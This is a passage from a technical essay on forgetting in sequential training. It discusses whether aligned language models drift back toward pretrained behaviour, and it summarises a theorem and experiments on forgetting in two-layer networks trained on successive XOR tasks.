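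The amount of pretraining data is harder to fit into the linear theory. Suppose a million pretraining examples favour an output of 0 and 1,000 alignment examples favour 1. A model trained on all of them together would output about 0.001. A model trained first on the pretraining examples and then on the alignment examples outputs 1, because the loss during alignment includes only the 1,000 new examples. After pretraining, the size of the pretraining dataset can matter only through its effect on the weights. More data might, for instance, produce features that make the new behaviour a shallow adjustment, which almost any further training disturbs.

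A correlation between the amount of pretraining data and elasticity does not show what causes elasticity. Models with more pretraining data start alignment from different weights, with a different kernel, and their weights may need to move a different distance to learn the same behaviour. Larger models differ from smaller ones in the same ways. The correlation is compatible with elasticity depending on the data, on the distance, or on the data through their effect on the distance.

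Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would keep the pretrained model fixed and vary only how far alignment moves the weights, for example with a penalty on that distance. The other would continue training on data that favour neither the pretrained nor the aligned behaviour. In a linear model, forgetting caused by such data can shift the old predictions in either direction. If language models still moved consistently toward their pretrained behaviour, the labels could not be the cause, and a pull like the one Ji and colleagues propose would become much more plausible.

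### A theory for nonlinear networks trained in sequence

Most exact results about forgetting assume a linear model. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, give bounds for a two-layer network on tasks that no linear model can solve. Each task, called an XOR after the logical operation "exclusive or", has four clusters of points. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin have a positive label, and two on opposite sides along a perpendicular direction have a negative label. The cluster directions of different tasks are perpendicular to each other.

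The network squares the output of each hidden unit, and only the first layer trains. The loss is the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as an example's margin grows and is zero once the margin reaches 1. The analysis covers the lazy regime, and training on each task stays on the sloping part of the loss. Each example then pushes on the weights with constant strength, so a new task changes the output on an old input x by approximately

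ηT × the average over the new examples x′ of (label × (x·x′)²)

where T is the number of gradient steps per task. The squared dot product is the network's kernel. Since the tasks' cluster directions are perpendicular, what remains is mostly noise. The noise around positive and negative clusters is equally strong, so its effects cancel if the new task has many examples, and with few examples the cancellation is incomplete.

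For a network with m hidden units, n examples per task and d input dimensions, the increase in the training loss on task k after K tasks is, up to logarithms, at most of order

ηT√(K−k)/(d√n) + ηT√(K−k)/(d² · polylog d) + η²T²K²/√m

where polylog d is a power of log d. The first term comes from the incomplete cancellation. The second comes from noise in the old inputs that happens to lie along the new clusters, and neither more data nor more width removes it. The third is the error of treating the network as linear. Forgetting vanishes as d grows if ηT is about d², n is about d²K, and m is at least about d⁸K⁴. Even for ten input dimensions and two tasks, that is 1.6 billion hidden units before constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires the noise to weaken slightly as d grows and allows only a slowly growing number of tasks.

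In this regime, training stops while every example still contributes to the gradient, so the nearest-solution rule plays no role. Each task adds roughly the same change to the weights wherever they are, and the order of the tasks hardly matters. A penalty on the distance from the previous task's weights only reduces the effective learning rate. For example, if the learning rate times the penalty coefficient is 0.01, the effective rate over 200 steps is 43% of the original. Taheri and colleagues conclude that such a penalty cannot fundamentally improve their bounds, although it might help networks that learn features.

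The experiments used far smaller networks than the theorem requires. With three XOR tasks, widening the network from 100 to 1,000 units reduced forgetting, but widening it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. With six tasks, doubling the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 initially lowered the loss on the first task but left it higher after the later tasks. More examples in the later tasks reduced forgetting of the first, both on the XOR data and on MNIST, where a network learned to tell 0 from 1 using 50 images and then 2 from 3 using increasing numbers of images.

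The Gaussian linear model predicts the opposite when the second teacher is far from the first, because training on more second-task examples then overwrites more of the weights. The two results are compatible, since extra data help the first task only if the second task does not conflict with it.
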